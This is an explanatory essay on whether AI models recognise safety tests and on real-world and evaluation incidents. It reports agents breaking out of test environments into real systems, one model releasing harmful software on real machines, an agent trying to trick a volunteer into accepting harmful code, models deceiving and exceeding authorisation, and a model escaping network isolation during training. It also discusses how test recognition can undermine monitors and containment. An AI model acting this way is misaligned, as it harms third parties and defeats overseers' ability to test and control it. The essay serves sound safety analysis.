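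The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. If the scores for tests and real transcripts followed normal distributions with the same spread, 0.89 would correspond to recognising about 81% of tests while mistaking 19% of real transcripts for tests, close to the refund agent's rates in the example.

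Part of that ability may come from telling chats apart from agent sessions rather than from recognizing tests. About three quarters of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, and the rest showed agents using tools. A model that labeled every chat a test and every agent session real would score about 0.60 from that distinction alone.

The results also depended on which questions were asked. On two sets of professional and programming tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance, yet it usually answered that the transcript came from a test. A model can apparently treat a task as worthwhile work and still recognise that it came from a test. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08, so Li and colleagues chose a separate set for each model.

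They regard their scores as an upper bound, because a model that can't identify a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. The models also judged finished transcripts, whereas an agent at work has seen only part of its task but can look for more clues.

Researchers with access to a model's internal calculations can look there, instead of asking the model, for signs that it can tell a test from real use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier that read these calculations separated test prompts from real ones in all six open-weight models studied, with scores above 0.7 on the same scale. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes the two, but a classifier can find information that a model never uses.

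### Whether recognition changes what models do

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, researchers have to change its belief about being tested while keeping the task the same. Apollo and OpenAI did this in a 2025 study in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. After training, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But when the team altered the model's written reasoning, covert actions became less common if the reasoning mentioned a test and more common if it did not. The team therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

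Other researchers find a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanies tests, then strengthen or suppress it, which they call steering. According to Li and colleagues, two independent studies from 2025 and Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026) all found that steering changed safety-relevant behaviour.

This is good evidence that h₁ and h₂ differ for some models and tasks, but it doesn't show how large the difference is in real use. Suppressing a pattern may disturb other things the model does, so some of the change may be a side effect. Both halves of the comparison are also tests, and a model with one cue suppressed may respond to others. Li and colleagues leave open whether models act on their recognition of a test when nobody has asked about it.

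A bad result is therefore easier to interpret than a good one, which could mean either that the model is safe or that it recognised the test. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests found that it deceived more than its predecessor and tended to exceed the user's authorisation. The tests exposed these faults whether or not the model recognised them as tests. It might have behaved better in real use, but a developer can't safely assume so.

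### When models mistake reality for a test

An agent can also make the opposite mistake. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. In 2026 Meta and Google also disclosed test environments that turned out to be connected to real systems.

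Anthropic's models were told to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional network. They were also told that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded about the systems | What it then did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | They were real, though in two runs it decided that they must be part of the exercise | Continued |
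| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | They were simulated, after it had considered that they might be real | Continued |
| Internal research model | 1 | They were simulated at first, but real later on | Stopped |

Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' date was in 2026. It released harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. When those systems responded, it assumed they were part of the simulation.

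Opus 4.7 identified the targets as real and carried on, which shows that a model can also recognise real use without changing its conduct. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (the model's tendency to act as its developers intend), because the models had false information from a source they had every reason to trust. That defence is reasonable for the early part of each run, but weaker once a model had evidence that its target was real. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 behaved less than ideally in going as far as it did, whatever it believed.

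The newest of the three models was the only one that stopped. Anthropic acknowledges that six runs in three different scenarios can't show that newer models are better at stopping.

For a deployed agent, such mistakes add b × h₁ to the rate of harm. If the refund agent mistook 1% of real conversations for tests and did something harmful in 1% of those, this alone would cause one harmful act in every 10,000 conversations. An odd customer or a strange date might trigger the mistake.

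### Simulated and live tests at the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has run agents both in simulation and on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July 2026. The institute left internet access open so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block misuse. In ten runs, agents took actions outside their task that targeted real people or organisations.

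| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting harmful code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the first alert and has found no resulting harm.

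The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) covers a separate set of AISI tests, run entirely in simulation. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

GPT-5.6 Sol is the only model that appears in both sets of results. Its rate of bad outcomes was 6.3% in simulation and 2.9%, or one run in 35, on the live internet. The 95% confidence interval for the live rate extends from below 0.1% to about 15%, which includes the simulated rate, so the difference doesn't show that the model behaves better when the consequences are real. The tasks also differed, and a bad outcome meant a completed attack in simulation but any unsanctioned action in the live runs.

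Some agents in the live runs found and used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left online, so the runs were not independent. In some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. That doesn't fully explain why agents went beyond the task, because they also did so in runs where they had all the information they needed. AISI is not certain when the agents understood that their actions were real.

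The software developer Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising", given open internet access and disabled filters. His criticism of the precautions is fair, and AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is introducing live monitoring. The institute defends testing models under permissive conditions as a way to find such behaviour before the public encounters it. Testing with the filters on would have given better evidence about the released product but weaker evidence about the model itself.

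### Why the most useful comparisons are missing

Measuring the same system in tests and in real use can reveal that its behaviour changes, even if nobody knows why. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust of Volkswagen diesel cars on ordinary roads and found nitrogen oxides at many times the legal limit, although the cars had passed the official laboratory test. Volkswagen later admitted that its software recognised the test and reduced emissions while it lasted. The researchers detected the difference without reading the software, by measuring the same cars in both settings, and the few drives this took did little harm.

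Nobody can do the same for an agent's most serious failures. Suppose the refund agent deletes the order database in one out of 100,000 simulated conversations, and the shop wants to confirm that the real rate is below one in 10,000. By the rule of three, the shop needs about 30,000 real conversations without a deletion. If the real rate is one in 10,000, it should expect three deletions in that many conversations.

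Trials with hired participants don't solve this. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues typed their own messages, but the company, its policy and its database still came from a benchmark. An agent could recognise such a trial as easily as a fully simulated one. If it did, comparing the two kinds of trial would show how realistic the simulated customers are, but not how the agent behaves when it believes it is in real use.

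Developers can collect some of the missing data by counting attempts instead of completed harm. If a separate program holds commands to delete a database until a person approves them, the shop can let the agent handle 30,000 real conversations and record how often it tries to delete one. If the agent tries once in 10,000 conversations and the program stops 95% of attempts, the expected loss falls from three databases to 0.15. The record includes only the attempts the program detects, so developers also have to test how many it misses.

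This works for actions that are easy to identify, such as deleting data or sending money, but less well for harm that consists of many harmless-looking steps or becomes visible only months later.

### More realistic tests, measured awareness and limited release

Making tests more realistic reduces how often an agent recognises them. Replaying real conversations is the most realistic method, but the replayed conversations still contain another model's replies. Li and colleagues found that every model they asked judged conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 to be more like real use than those with other models. Rewriting up to nine of the last messages did not remove such differences between model families. A new model's judgement of whether it is in a test may therefore depend on which older model wrote the original replies.

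Realism also has a drawback, because an agent that has seen many tests that look exactly like real work has less reason to believe that a real system is real. Anthropic points out that its tests often include realistic details, so the models could not treat a realistic target as clear evidence that they had left the exercise. It also notes that internet access makes a test both more realistic and more dangerous. Training an agent to behave the same way whatever it believes would deal with both mistaking a test for real use and mistaking real use for a test, but developers need tests to find out whether that training has worked.

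Li and colleagues recommend reporting a recognition score next to every safety result. This would let readers discount a good result on a test that nearly every model can identify. A low score is weaker evidence that models can't recognize the test, since the researchers may have asked the wrong questions. Developers also have to avoid training a model to stop mentioning tests, because it might still recognize them.

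With a limited release, developers can observe some of an agent's behaviour in real use instead of predicting it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how some of the company's employees used a model built for long tasks and saw failures that the tests before release had missed. OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after building new tests from these incidents, training the model further and adding a monitor that follows the whole course of a task. OpenAI reports that improvements on the new tests led to safer behaviour in real use.

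Most safety tests lack that kind of comparison, though it is the company's own account of one model. Tests built from past incidents cover failures that someone has already seen. A model trained against a test will also tend to look better on that test than elsewhere, as with the drone controller that Senczyszyn and colleagues retrained in wind. And an agent may recognise monitoring just as it recognises a test, so one that behaves well among watched employees may not behave well where nobody is watching.

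### Safety cases before training

Limited release can't prevent harm that occurs before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. On 20 September 2026, another OpenAI model got past the company's network isolation during training and gained limited internet access. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI then halted the training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

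The idea that developers should justify training as well as release is older. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that they should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and counted training as part of development. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for documenting the safety of its most advanced training runs. As The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports, they cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model, and rest on three kinds of safeguard:

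- **Alignment training:** developers remove tasks that reward cheating, and track how often the model recognises tests. Above a set level of recognition, the run may not proceed.
- **Containment:** developers isolate the model, and use versions of it to search for gaps in the isolation.
- **Monitoring:** a live system looks for harmful actions and can pause a run automatically, while records that nobody can alter preserve what happened.

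Senior managers would have to approve a run, and staff could record their objections. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) thinks the proposal would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full. He doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and worries that it relies on a list of known risks. He would also count an attempted harmful act as an incident even if something prevented it. Developers would then have the counts of attempts they need to compare tests with real use.

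Researchers who work on safety cases in other industries question how AI developers use the term. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, want to rethink the foundations of such cases. A safety case applies only to a stated use. A training run has no customers or tasks yet, so a safety case for it can't support a later decision to let the model issue refunds. That decision needs its own argument, much as UN Regulation 185 requires one for each automated driving system. The argument must also do more than list precautions. It must explain why they are enough for this model and what result would prove them inadequate.

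The proposal's advantage over tests of behaviour is that containment can support a claim of safety without a prediction of how the model will behave. A model can't reach the internet from a computer that has no connection to it, whether the model treats the situation as a test or as real use. But the September incident showed that this holds only if the containment has no gaps. OpenAI searches for gaps by having its strongest models try to escape, and a model that detected the exercise and held back would make the containment look stronger than it is. Tests by human attackers and conventional security checks don't have this weakness.

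OpenAI has since extended the approach. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Models have no live internet access during frontier training. The company says greater confidence justifies slower releases. It still produces the evidence and is the main judge of it, although a committee of its foundation's board oversees some decisions.

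At the end of November OpenAI also proposed common limits for the industry. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), developers would have to show that their safeguards are enough before they build more powerful systems, and the first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. One proposed measure is perplexity, which is based on how well a model predicts the next piece of text. It could help developers agree on how capable a model is, but two models with the same perplexity can behave completely differently when they believe nobody is testing them.
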